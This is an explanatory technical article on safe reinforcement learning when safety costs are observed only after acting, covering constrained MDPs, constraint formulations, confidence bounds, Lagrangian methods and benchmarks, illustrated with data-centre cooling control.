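# Learning safety costs from observed outcomes in reinforcement learning

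## What does it mean to know a safety cost only from its outcomes?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings respond, and it receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Over many rounds, the agent comes to choose actions that bring more reward more often. Engineers have used the method for games, robots, cooling systems and the fine-tuning of large language models.

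In many of these uses, some quantity, such as a temperature, a pressure or the gap to the car in front, has to stay within bounds whatever the reward. Safe reinforcement learning studies how an agent can earn reward while keeping to such bounds. The problem is easier when an engineer can write a formula for the quantity, because the agent can then calculate an action's effect on it before acting. Often nobody can write that formula. In the observed-cost setting, the agent learns the safety cost of an action in a given situation only by taking it and recording what happens.

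### A cooling plant, one step at a time

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates such a cost with the temperature in a data centre, which the agent senses only after it has chosen an action. Cooling units blow cold air into the aisles between the server racks, and sensors measure the temperature there. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at 30 to 40 per cent of a typical data centre's energy use. Slowing the fans can therefore save a lot of electricity, but it also lets heat from the servers warm the aisles. ASHRAE (2025), the society of heating and air-conditioning engineers, recommends a maximum temperature of 27 °C.

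In a simple example, a controller sets the fan speed in one such room every five minutes. The state, s, is the set of readings the controller has before it acts, which here are the server load, the outside temperature and the aisle temperature. The action, a, is the fan speed, and s and a together form a state-action pair. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "run the fans at 80 per cent whenever the load is high". The reward is the negative of the energy used, so saving energy raises it. The cost is the number of degrees by which the aisle exceeds 26 °C, or zero if it doesn't. A cost limit of 1 then corresponds to ASHRAE's 27 °C. An episode is a run of fixed length, here ten steps, or fifty minutes. Real rooms need larger states and actions. Zhan and colleagues use about 80 readings in the state and, for a room with 11 cooling units, 22 numbers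 in the action.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of states, actions, the probability of moving from each state to each next state under each action, a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a limit for each cost. Eitan Altman set out the theory of CMDPs in a 1999 book. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that keep every cost within its limit. A cost above its limit is called a violation.

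One step of the interaction runs as follows.

1. The agent reads the current state s.
2. It chooses an action a by its policy, and the fans change speed.
3. Five minutes later it receives the reward, the next state and a cost C.
4. It adds all of this to its records, revises its policy if the new data warrant it, and starts again from the next state.

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) analyses a version in which the agent plays a number of such episodes, always from the same starting state. The agent does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs, and can learn about them only from its own records.

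The cost C is capitalised because it is random. Airflow and sensor readings vary, so the same fan speed under the same load gives a slightly different reading each time. Efroni and colleagues treat each cost as a random draw between 0 and 1 (costs in degrees can be rescaled to fit) whose mean the agent does not know. In the cooling example, that unknown mean is c(s,a). *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) expresses the same idea as a "cost kernel", a probability distribution over costs for each state-action pair. Suppose the controller runs the fans at 60 per cent under heavy load on three occasions and records costs of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5. Its natural estimate of c(s,a) is the average, 0.6. It has learned nothing about the cost of running the fans at 50 per cent under the same load.

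Some cost signals carry less information than a temperature in degrees. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), the cost is 0 for a safe state and 1 for a violation, and the agent has to learn both this cost function and the dynamics from data. With only that signal, a temperature controller with a 27 °C limit would learn that 27.1 °C was too hot but would get no warning at 26.9 °C that it was close to the limit.

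### What a formula would allow

Fan power is a closed-form cost, meaning that an explicit formula gives its value for any state and action, tried or untried. Zhan and colleagues note that it grows with the cube of fan speed, so a fan at 80 per cent speed draws about half of its full power. The aisle temperature has no reliable formula, because it depends on which servers are busy, where they stand and how several cooling units affect one another.

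In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran an agent on the chiller plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The agent had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. At each decision, it sampled about 100,000 candidate actions that already met the action constraints, which took only arithmetic to check. To check the constraints on sensor readings, it needed a trained model to predict those readings. Luo and colleagues required that the agent never break an action constraint, but they found it impossible to guarantee hard limits on future readings.

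An agent can also differentiate a formula. Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so near full speed a 1 per cent cut in speed saves about 3 per cent of power, and the agent knows which way to change the speed and roughly how far. The agent has no formula for the temperature, so it has to change the speed and measure the result, and noise in the readings can easily hide the effect of a small change. A formula also allows proofs about untested speeds, because one can compute the worst value over every fan speed between 60 and 80 per cent. Temperature readings at 60 and 80 per cent prove nothing about the temperature at 70. It probably lies between the two readings, but that is an assumption about the physics of the room which somebody has to supply.

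A written rule is not quite enough to determine a safety cost before acting. One of the constraints in Luo and colleagues' plant capped a temperature using nested minima and maxima of measurements and values the facility manager had chosen. Anyone could evaluate it once the readings were in, but it was of little use before the action because it needed a temperature the plant had not yet produced. "Degrees above 26" has the same defect. It converts a temperature into a cost, but doesn't predict what temperature a fan speed will produce.

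Much of the theory sets this difficulty aside. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) and *Learning with Safety Constraints* (2020) both assume that the agent knows the cost function, and both say that their results extend easily to an unknown one. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, explain that learning the rewards and costs is easier than learning how states follow one another, so it does not change the leading terms in the number of samples. This is a fair claim about samples, but it leaves out exposure, the number of times the agent takes an unsafe action while learning. Unless it has some other sign of the danger, an agent learns that a fan speed overheats the room only by overheating the room, even if it needs few samples in total.

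### A simulator that answers any question

A simulator falls between the formula and the live plant. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the theory by whether the agent can query a simulator, interacts with the real environment in sequence, or has only a fixed log of past operation.

Theorists call the idealised simulator a generative model. Liu and colleagues define it as an oracle that takes any state-action pair and returns an independent sample of the next state. If the cost is also unknown, the natural extension returns a sample of C too. Chen and colleagues point out that such access removes the need for exploration, since the agent can query any pair at will. *Learning with Safety Constraints* uses this access to sample every state-action pair the same number of times. In a room with 20 load levels and 5 fan speeds, taking 100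 samples of each pair requires 10,000 queries, and 100 of them run the slowest fans under the heaviest load. This does no damage in software, but nobody would permit it in the building. The agent also could not arrange it quickly there, because it does not control the load and would have to wait for the servers to get busy.

In that part of the literature, Liu and colleagues distinguish relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may violate the constraint slightly, from strict feasibility, where it may not violate it at all. Strict feasibility takes more samples. Their bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the largest margin by which any policy could stay within the limit, so halving the margin quadruples the bound. Both definitions apply only to the final policy, so neither limits how far the queries made during learning can exceed the constraint.

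Good simulators of real cooling systems are hard to find. Zhan and colleagues report that those based on fluid dynamics are difficult to calibrate and still far from the behaviour of actual rooms. Luo and colleagues had none, and their plant delivered one sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day. They also had somewhat less than a year of logs from the old rule-based controller. That controller was deterministic, so many of its actions never varied, and models trained on the logs often ignored the action and predicted from the state alone. Learning from a fixed log exposes the plant to no new risk, but the log contains little information about actions that the old controller avoided.

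### Ways of writing the limit

"Keep the cost within the limit" can mean several things, and the same behavior can be safe under one meaning and unsafe under another. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven formulations. In the table, h is the step number within an episode, ξ is the limit, and U is a set of unsafe states. The formulas omit the discount factors that the survey uses to shrink later costs in the sums.

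| Form | Condition | In the server room |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \xi$ | Episode totals average at most 6 |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_h \mathbb{1}(s_h \in U)\right] \le \xi$ | On average, at most half a step per episode is above 27 °C |
| Chance of any unsafe state | $\mathbb{P}\left[\text{some } s_h \in U\right] \le \xi$ | At most one episode in 20 goes above 27 °C |
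| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}\left[c(s_h,a_h)\right] \le \xi_h$ for every h | At each step, the cost averages at most 1 across episodes |
| Total, with probability one | $\mathbb{P}\left[\sum_h c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1$ | No episode totals more than 6 |
| Every step, with probability one, fixed limit | $\mathbb{P}\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi\right] = 1$ for every h | No step costs more than 1 |
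| Every step, with probability one, changing limit | $\mathbb{P}\left[c(s_h,a_h) \le \xi_h\right] = 1$ for every h | The same, with a limit that varies during the episode |

A cumulative constraint limits the expected total cost, while a step-wise constraint limits the cost at every step. An episode can meet one limit and break the other. Suppose the budget for the total is 6 and the step-wise limit is 1. Nine steps of cost 0 followed by one step of cost 5 add up to 5, which is within the budget, but the last step violates the step-wise limit. In the room, this is 45 minutes at or below 26 °C followed by a reading of 31 °C, which is four degrees over the step-wise limit. Ten steps of cost 1 each meet the step-wise limit but add up to 10, which exceeds the budget.

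Applying the budget to the expected total loosens the constraint further. If nine episodes out of ten total 0 and the tenth totals 50, the average is 5, which is within the budget of 6. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a limit on the expected total a soft constraint because it permits state-action pairs whose cost far exceeds the limit, provided the agent rarely reaches them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a framework with a positive budget for violations cannot express a state-wise constraint.

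The right form depends on the harm. Wear on a compressor accumulates, so a budget suits it. A server that shuts down at 31 °C will do so even if the previous hour was cool. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface. Careful earlier steps don't make up for one careless release. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank hard constraints as the strongest, followed by those that hold with a stated probability and then those that are merely encouraged. They put limits on the expected total in the weakest group. Wachi and colleagues count this formulation among the most popular in the field, largely because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward and so fits existing algorithms.

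Wachi and colleagues show that a limit on the total can be rewritten as a changing step-wise limit, equal at each step to the remaining budget. In the ten-step example, this limit starts at 6 and is still 6 after nine cool steps, so the step of cost 5 is allowed and leaves 1. An agent that can enforce a changing step-wise limit with probability one can therefore enforce a limit on the total with probability one. One can also choose a fixed step-wise limit that is stricter than necessary. Over ten steps, a limit of 0.6 per step guarantees a total of at most 6, though it forbids many harmless episodes.

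Even the strictest constraint in the table does not account for noise in the cost. The c in these formulas is a fixed function of state and action, so "with probability one" covers randomness in which states and actions occur, but not in the cost itself. Suppose a fan speed has a mean cost of 0.8, and each reading is either 0.3 or 1.3 with equal probability. The mean is within a limit of 1, but about half of the readings exceed it. *Safety by Design* (2026), which treats one-off decisions rather than long episodes, requires the realised cost to stay below a known threshold with high probability. It keeps separate allowances for the randomness of the cost and the error in the estimated mean. That separation seems right, because more data reduces the error but not the randomness.

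Wachi and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, divide algorithms into those that aim for safety throughout training and those that aim for it only once learning has settled. The distinction hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters in a plant, where training can cause real overheating. It also matters how violations are added up across episodes. Suppose the limit on the expected total is 6, and the agent's policies in two successive episodes have expected totals of 9 and 3. If undershoots can cancel overshoots, the violations sum to zero. If only overshoots count, they sum to 3. Efroni and colleagues use both measures and treat the one without cancellation as the stronger guarantee, since a small value on it implies a small value on the other, but not the reverse.

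### What the setting assumes

The interaction loop looks almost free of assumptions, but what an agent can conclude from its records depends on quite a few of them.

Averaging works here because the plant reports a cost promptly and accurately for every pair the agent tries. The reports can be noisy, as long as the errors cancel out over repetitions. If a sensor always reads one degree low, the error doesn't cancel, and more readings only make the agent more confident in the wrong number. Luo and colleagues saw a similar problem when one chiller was running. Its outlet sensor and the sensor on the common pipe should have agreed but didn't always, until a recalibration produced a sudden jump. Prompt reports let the agent link a cost to the action that caused it. In the same plant, a change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the order in which chillers switch on could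 change only every few weeks, under rules that balanced their running time over similar periods. Luo and colleagues left the switching order out of the live experiment. Costs can also be missing or misleading, and some problems provide only labels, preferences or demonstrations instead.

The cost depends only on the current state and action. If it also depended on what happened an hour ago, the readings of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.5 would not be three measurements of the same number, and their average would mean little. Luo and colleagues concede that their 50 sensor readings may not capture everything relevant about the plant. The readings could easily miss heat stored in a concrete floor, for example. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* mentions costs that belong to a whole trajectory and do not split into a sum over steps, which leaves no c(s,a) to learn.

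As long as the cost function does not drift, a reading from January is as useful as one from June, and the estimate keeps improving as data accumulate. But chillers lose capacity over months and years as scale, dirt and corrosion build up, and regain it at once after cleaning. Each cleaning changes the relation between settings and temperatures, so part of what the agent has learned goes out of date.

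Because the agent has been told the limit, it has only one unknown to estimate and can judge each reading as it arrives. People choose the limit, and they choose differently. The ASHRAE letter that gives 27 °C also reports a Facebook data centre at 29.4 °C and a Microsoft one in Dublin at 35 °C. Limits can also be hard to state. According to Luo and colleagues, facility managers could readily tell whether a situation broke a rule but found it very hard to list the rules beforehand. Some of the limits they did set were so tight that the old controller broke them too. A budget for a total is even harder to choose, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* says that choosing one takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment.

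Efroni and colleagues formally assume that some policy meets the limit. If none does, the search has no solution. This assumption can fail in practice, as the action constraints in Luo and colleagues' plant sometimes combined to rule out every action.

The final assumption is that the agent can survive a violation and learn from it. This assumption matters most, because an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot avoid violations. Dalal and colleagues point out that an agent that begins with a random policy has to enter bad states often enough for the penalty in its reward to affect its choices. Conventional algorithms also assume ergodicity, which means that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other. Wachi and colleagues observe that ergodicity fails in many applications, since an agent cannot recover by itself from a catastrophe.

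A small amount of violation was acceptable in the building cooling systems that Luo and colleagues worked with. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that their agent handed control back to the existing controller whenever it found no safe action. Zhan and colleagues worked with production data centres, where no violations were acceptable. To compare their method fully with others, they built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit.

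### What particular methods add

Even if all these assumptions hold, an action that the agent has never tried in a given state could have any cost. To infer anything about that cost before the agent tries the action, a method needs a further assumption, either one that links untried state-action pairs to tried ones or one that provides a safe starting point.

A controller usually infers the cost of untried settings from tried ones by assuming that the cost changes smoothly. Suppose an engineer guarantees that the mean cost changes by at most 0.1 for each percentage point of fan speed, and the controller has established that the mean cost is 0.4 at 70 per cent. The mean cost at 65 per cent is then at most 0.9, so the controller knows this speed is within the limit of 1 without trying it. At 60 per cent the upper bound is 1.4, so the controller cannot rule out a violation. This reasoning depends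 on the engineer's figure being correct. If the true figure is 0.2, the mean cost at 65 per cent could be 1.4, and the controller could exceed the limit at a speed it had wrongly concluded was safe.

Smoothness also explains an apparent disagreement about how hard it is to handle unknown costs. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* calls the extension to unknown costs easy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also extends its arguments to them, but has to assume that the cost and reward functions belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which roughly means that they are smooth to a stated degree. With a finite table of states and actions, an agent can in principle visit every entry and average its readings. When fan speed and temperature vary continuously, the agent may never see exactly the same pair twice, and without some form of smoothness it can't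 use past readings to inform its next decision.

Zhao and colleagues list the assumptions behind each method they review. Dalal and colleagues' method assumes that the cost is linear in the action. Another method requires a particular model of how a vehicle steers, and a third requires smooth dynamics and a default policy that is already safe. Safe starting points like this are common. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) use a safe baseline policy in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) uses one known safe action in each state.

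Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement. A promise of zero violations is therefore only as reliable as the added assumption behind it, which has to be checked against the plant. Dalal and colleagues justify their assumption with the equations of heat transfer, under which temperature responds gradually. This is persuasive for fan speed, but Luo and colleagues' agent could also switch whole pieces of equipment on and off, which can't be done in the small steps that a smoothness assumption requires.

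## How can an agent keep its total cost within a budget using samples alone?

A limit on expected total cost is the easiest kind to meet from samples alone, as long as the agent may exceed it while learning. If the states and actions fit in a small table, the agent can try every entry, average the costs it records there, estimate how far each average might be from the true mean, and take that error into account when planning. It therefore needs no guarantee of smoothness and no safe starting point.

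### How many readings are enough

Suppose each cost lies between 0 and 1, an episode has ten steps, and the budget for the total is 1. The agent can then afford an average cost of 0.10 per step. At one fan speed its readings average 0.08, and it needs to know whether running at that speed all the time would keep it within the budget. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer. For n independent readings between 0 and 1, it bounds the probability that their average, ĉ, differs from the true mean, c, by r or more:

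$$P\left(|\hat{c} - c| \ge r\right) \le 2e^{-2nr^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for r gives the radius of a 95 per cent confidence interval:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 100 readings the radius is about 0.136, so the true mean could be anywhere from 0 to 0.216, and the agent cannot tell whether it is within the limit. With 10,000 readings the radius is about 0.014, so the interval runs from 0.066 to 0.094, entirely below the limit of 0.10. The agent needs at least about 4,600 readings to confirm that it is within the limit, which takes sixteen days at one reading every five minutes, even if the server load never changes. The radius shrinks only with the square root of n, so if the mean were 0.09, the agent would need four times as many readings.

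A 95 per cent interval can fail one time in twenty. That is too often for an agent that relies on a thousand intervals and recomputes them after every episode. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, use a wider radius that holds for every pair and every episode at once:

$$r = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{4\ln(T \cdot |X| \cdot |A| \cdot m/\delta)}{N}}\right\}$$

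Here T is the number of episodes, |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of constraints, N is the number of visits to the state-action pair, and δ is the accepted chance that any interval fails. The same situation at two different steps counts as two states, so a room with 20 load levels, ten steps and 5 fan speeds has 1,000 pairs. Over 10,000 episodes with one constraint and δ = 0.05, a pair that the agent visits in every episode ends with a radius of about 0.087. This is six times the earlier figure, so an average of 0.08 no longer proves that the mean is below 0.10.

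### Planning with the lowest plausible costs

Efroni and colleagues use intervals like these in an algorithm called OptCMDP. Before each episode, it computes an interval for every mean cost and every transition probability. It then replaces each unknown cost with an optimistic estimate, the lower end of its interval, and looks for the highest-reward policy whose total cost under these estimates fits the budget.

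It finds that policy by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities q(h,s,a) that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. The expected total cost is the sum of these probabilities multiplied by the costs, so the budget becomes a single linear constraint. Further constraints require the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Dividing q(h,s,a) by the total probability of being in state s at step h gives the probability that the policy chooses action a there. If the solution gives a probability of 0.1 to "heavy load, fans at 60 per cent" and 0.3 to "heavy load, fans at 80 per cent" at the same step, and zero to other speeds, the agent under heavy load at that step runs the fans at 60 per cent a quarter of the time. Because the transition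 probabilities are uncertain too, OptCMDP solves an extended program that also chooses the most favourable ones within their intervals.

The best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Suppose an episode consists of one decision with a limit of 0.6 on the expected cost, and slow fans cost 0.9 while fast fans cost 0.3. Slow fans save more energy, so the best policy chooses them as often as the limit allows, which is with probability 0.5. Its expected cost is exactly 0.6, although on average half of the episodes cost 0.9.

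Optimism ensures that the search has a solution, provided that the intervals hold, because the best policy that fits the budget also appears to fit under optimistic estimates. A cautious planner would conclude at the start that no policy fits, because the agent has tried nothing and every pair might cost 1. Optimism also makes the agent explore. The agent estimates that untried pairs cost 0, so it has a reason to try any that might bring reward, and it raises a pair's estimate if the observed costs are high.

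The drawback is that the agent learns about bad actions by taking them. Suppose the readings at another fan speed average 0.20, twice the allowed level. After 100 readings, the optimistic estimate from the simple 95 per cent interval is still 0.064, so the agent may keep running the fans at that speed. The lower end of the interval rises above 0.10 only after about 185 readings. Algorithms that aim for zero violations plan with pessimistic estimates instead, and have to start from behaviour already known to be safe.

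### Violations that cancel out

Theorists judge such an algorithm by two sums over all K episodes. Regret adds up how much expected reward each episode's policy loses compared with the best policy that meets the limit. Cumulative violation adds up how far each policy's expected total cost, C, exceeds the limit ξ:

$$\text{violation} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\, C_k - \xi)$$

The maximum makes this the stronger of the two measures, because episodes below the limit cannot cancel episodes above it. Suppose the limit is 10 and an agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 20. Each pair of episodes adds nothing to the net sum but adds 10 to the violation, which reaches 5,000 after 1,000 episodes. Regret also needs the maximum, because an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one, and the extra reward would otherwise offset losses in other episodes.

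For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues prove that both sums, without cancellation, grow roughly as

$$\sqrt{S \mathcal{N} H^4 K}$$

where S is the number of states, $\mathcal{N}$ the largest number of states that can follow any one pair, and H the length of an episode. Four times as many episodes only double the total, so the average violation per episode halves. This is a worst-case bound, and a loose one for small problems. With 20 load levels that can follow one another freely and ten steps per episode, it comes to about 2,000 times the square root of K, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ten steps cannot cost more than 10, so the bound promises nothing until the agent has played at least 40,000 episodes, or nearly four years of fifty-minute runs.

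The other difficulty is computation. The extended program for this room has about 20,000 unknowns, and the number grows with the square of the number of states. Most practical algorithms use the Lagrangian method instead. The agent maximises its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. This turns a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones. Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms of this kind but could bound only the violation with cancellation. They left open whether a stronger guarantee was possible.

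Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, trace the weaker guarantee to the method's behaviour rather than to the proof. The multiplier and the policy keep reacting to each other, so the policies alternate between exceeding the limit and staying under it. A policy drawn at random from the whole run would meet the limit in expectation, but any particular one might not. They damp these swings with regularisation, rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness and shrinking the multiplier slightly at every update so that old violations do not affect it indefinitely. With these changes the policies settle down, and the total violation, counted without letting episodes under the limit offset those over it, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. In their experiments on simple environments, the version without regularisation did not achieve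 this.

The rate they proved, which Stradi and colleagues give as $T^{0.93}$ for T episodes, is barely slower than linear growth. Over 10,000 episodes, and leaving out constants, the bound is about 5,250, where a square root would give 100. Halving the average violation per episode would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. Stradi and colleagues recover the square-root rate with a method that also improves the policy directly. Their multiplier takes only two values. It is zero if the current policy meets the limit under optimistic cost estimates, and otherwise (L+1)/ρ, where L is the number of steps and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. With ten steps and a margin of 2, the multiplier is either 0 or 5.5. The higher value ensures that no policy can gain by breaking the limit. However, the algorithm takes ρ as an input, so someone has to know this margin before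 the agent has measured any costs.

### Estimating costs with a neural network

A table can't list every possible state of a plant with 80 continuous sensor readings, so deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, which give similar estimates for similar inputs. A cost critic is a network that predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy, whereas a cost model predicts only the immediate cost.

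The agent trains the critic from its own records. Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023), in *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, store each step in a replay buffer as a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state. For a stored step, the critic's prediction ought to equal the recorded cost plus the predicted future cost from the next state, which gives the target

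$$y = c + \gamma \, Q_c(s', a')$$

Here Q_c is the critic, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the current policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q_c(s,a) and y. Suppose the recorded cost is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic predicts 10 from the next state. The target y is then 10.9, so if the critic currently predicts 9 for (s,a), the update raises that prediction.

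Markowitz and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier keeps changing. A single critic for "reward minus λ times cost" would be out of date after every change of λ. With two, the agent can combine their predictions at whatever the price currently is. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, write the result as a loss for the actor, the network that chooses actions:

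$$\text{actor loss} = -Q_r + \lambda Q_c$$

where Q_r is the reward critic. The actor learns to choose actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost.

The critic's target includes its own prediction, so its errors can compound. The actor makes this worse by favouring actions that the critic overrates. Markowitz and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated navigation problems in which they subtracted a penalty for obstacles from the reward. Two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, usually collected rewards well only when they nearly ignored the penalty. The researchers attributed this to errors in the value estimates, which distorted the balance between rewards and penalties. Similarly, an actor trained to minimise the estimates of a separate cost critic is likely to drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

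A measured total is therefore a useful check on the critic. Markowitz and colleagues adjust the multiplier using the average cost in the latest epoch, or batch of experience, so that it reflects the states the agent now visits. Liu, Zhang and Cong compare the critic's average prediction with the measured average for the epoch and subtract the difference, which they describe as a heuristic. One reason for caution is that discounting changes the scale. A cost of 25 spread evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted total of only about 2.5 when γ is 0.99, so a limit set for the undiscounted total can't be applied directly to the critic's prediction.

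### Why the multiplier reacts late

In the usual Lagrangian method, the agent updates the multiplier after each epoch by the rule

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{measured cost} - \text{limit})\right)$$

where η sets the size of the adjustment. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start λ at 0.001 and set η to 0.035 for several methods, with a limit of 25 and epochs of 20,000 steps. Suppose the average cost of an episode in the first epoch is 60. The new multiplier is

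$$0.001 + 0.035 \times (60 - 25) = 1.226$$

During that first epoch, a unit of cost weighed a thousandth as much as a unit of reward, so the agent had almost no reason to avoid cost. If the epoch contained 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, it produced 1,200 units of cost against a limit of 500. The multiplier could not have prevented this, because it rises only after the agent measures a violation. Even then the policy changes only gradually, because most of these algorithms restrict how far a single update can move it.

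The multiplier also lags when costs fall. If the average cost then drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.175 per epoch and is back at 0.001 after seven epochs. The agent is again almost indifferent to cost, so pursuing reward can take it back over the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong give this as one likely reason that costs under Lagrangian methods repeatedly swing around the limit. Belouadah and colleagues found that starting with a high multiplier often left PPO-Lagrangian, the standard method of this type, too cautious, while a low starting value could prolong its violations.

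Their own method, CSPO, adds a second penalty that applies only while the policy is over the limit. The penalty also depends on how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. CSPO corrects the policy more strongly when the response is weak and more gently when it is strong, to avoid overshooting. On Point Goal, a task in which a simple robot drives to a series of goals among hazards, CSPO took 3.1 epochs on average to return within the limit, still about 62,000 steps, while PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1 epochs. Faster recovery does not always mean fewer violations. CSPO averaged 66 violations per run on Point Goal against 112 for PPO-Lagrangian, but 104 against 83 on Point Button. The researchers' measure of violation frequency leaves out the first 30 per cent of training, when a multiplier that starts near zero gives the least protection.

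*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty function that begins to act before the agent reaches the limit. Above the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to the excess. Below it, the agent earns a small bonus that soon levels off. In the simplest setting, the bonus is 0.63 at 1 unit under the limit and 0.99 at 5 units under, so the agent gains little from extreme caution. The proof that this leads to the right policy requires a penalty factor at least as large as the ideal multiplier. That multiplier depends on the unknown costs, so in practice the factor needs tuning.

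Liu, Zhang and Cong keep the multiplier and give the actor extra guidance. When the critic predicts that an action will exceed the limit, their method tries up to 64 small random changes to the action and trains the actor towards one with a lower predicted cost. It does this only in training and does not correct the actions the agent takes. A second multiplier, which weights this guidance, never decreases, so the guidance returns at full strength if the policy exceeds the limit again.

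Each method ran for 500 test episodes after training. On a walking task with a cost limit of 25, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had an average cost of 27.1 and a standard deviation of 36.9. Adding the guidance reduced these to 1.5 and 3.1 and tripled the reward. The plain Lagrangian version of TD3 was erratic on a hopping task, with an average cost of 73 under a limit of 25, 7 under a limit of 15, and 390 under a limit of 5. On Point Goal, CVPO averaged 24.9, just within the limit, with a standard deviation of 25.3. Many of its episodes must have gone well over 25, which a limit on the expected total allows.

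### A simulated cost with a perfect sensor

Most of these results come from one family of simulated robot tasks. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, and *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended it with more robots, more tasks and better images. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, hits a pillar, or touches a fragile vase. In the velocity tasks, it earns more reward by moving faster but has to stay within a speed limit.

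The simulator tracks every object's position and speed, so a few lines of code can calculate the cost. The agent receives only the resulting number. These benchmarks therefore imitate the observed-cost setting with a perfect sensor, which reports every violation immediately and never raises a false alarm. They test whether an agent can learn from a cost signal, but not whether it could cope with the signal from a real plant. Belouadah and colleagues leave delayed and noisy cost signals to future work.

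In many tasks the robots also carry a simulated lidar, which measures the distance and direction of nearby hazards, so the hidden rule is often a simple function of what the agent already observes. By contrast, the temperature in a server aisle may depend on things that no sensor records. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, offer camera images as an alternative to the lidar readings and find that learning safe policies from the images remains largely unsolved.

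CRAX is a newer benchmark that runs the whole simulation on graphics processors, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. Its costs are again programmed rules, of five kinds:

- touching an obstacle or entering a hazard zone
- exceeding a speed limit
- rising above a set height
- putting a restricted limb on the ground
- leaving a permitted area

Most of these rules give a cost of 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, while the height cost grows with the excess. Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe methods on eight tasks, with ten runs of 500 million steps for each. They counted a policy as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The methods included PPO-Lagrangian, a variant whose multiplier reacts faster, and one that shows the agent how much of its budget remains. No method was best on all the tasks.

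These methods are far from learning on real equipment because they need so many steps. At one decision every five minutes, 500 million steps would take about 4,750 years. The 10 million steps in the CSPO experiments would take 95 years, and the 1 million steps in the shortest SGPC runs would take nearly ten.

### The case for a limit of zero

The usual limit of 25 comes from the benchmarks. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and 1,000 steps per episode, it lets a robot spend 2.5 per cent of its time in violation. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive limit for gradual costs such as battery use or wear. They argue that even one collision or other catastrophic failure is unacceptable, and that a positive limit for such failures becomes a setting that researchers adjust to suit the algorithm. When they raised the limit for existing methods from 0 to 15, the methods became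 much less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

A limit on the expected total is normally the weakest kind of constraint, mainly because good episodes can make up for bad ones. Setting the limit to zero also removes this weakness and makes the constraint one of the strictest. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode costs zero.

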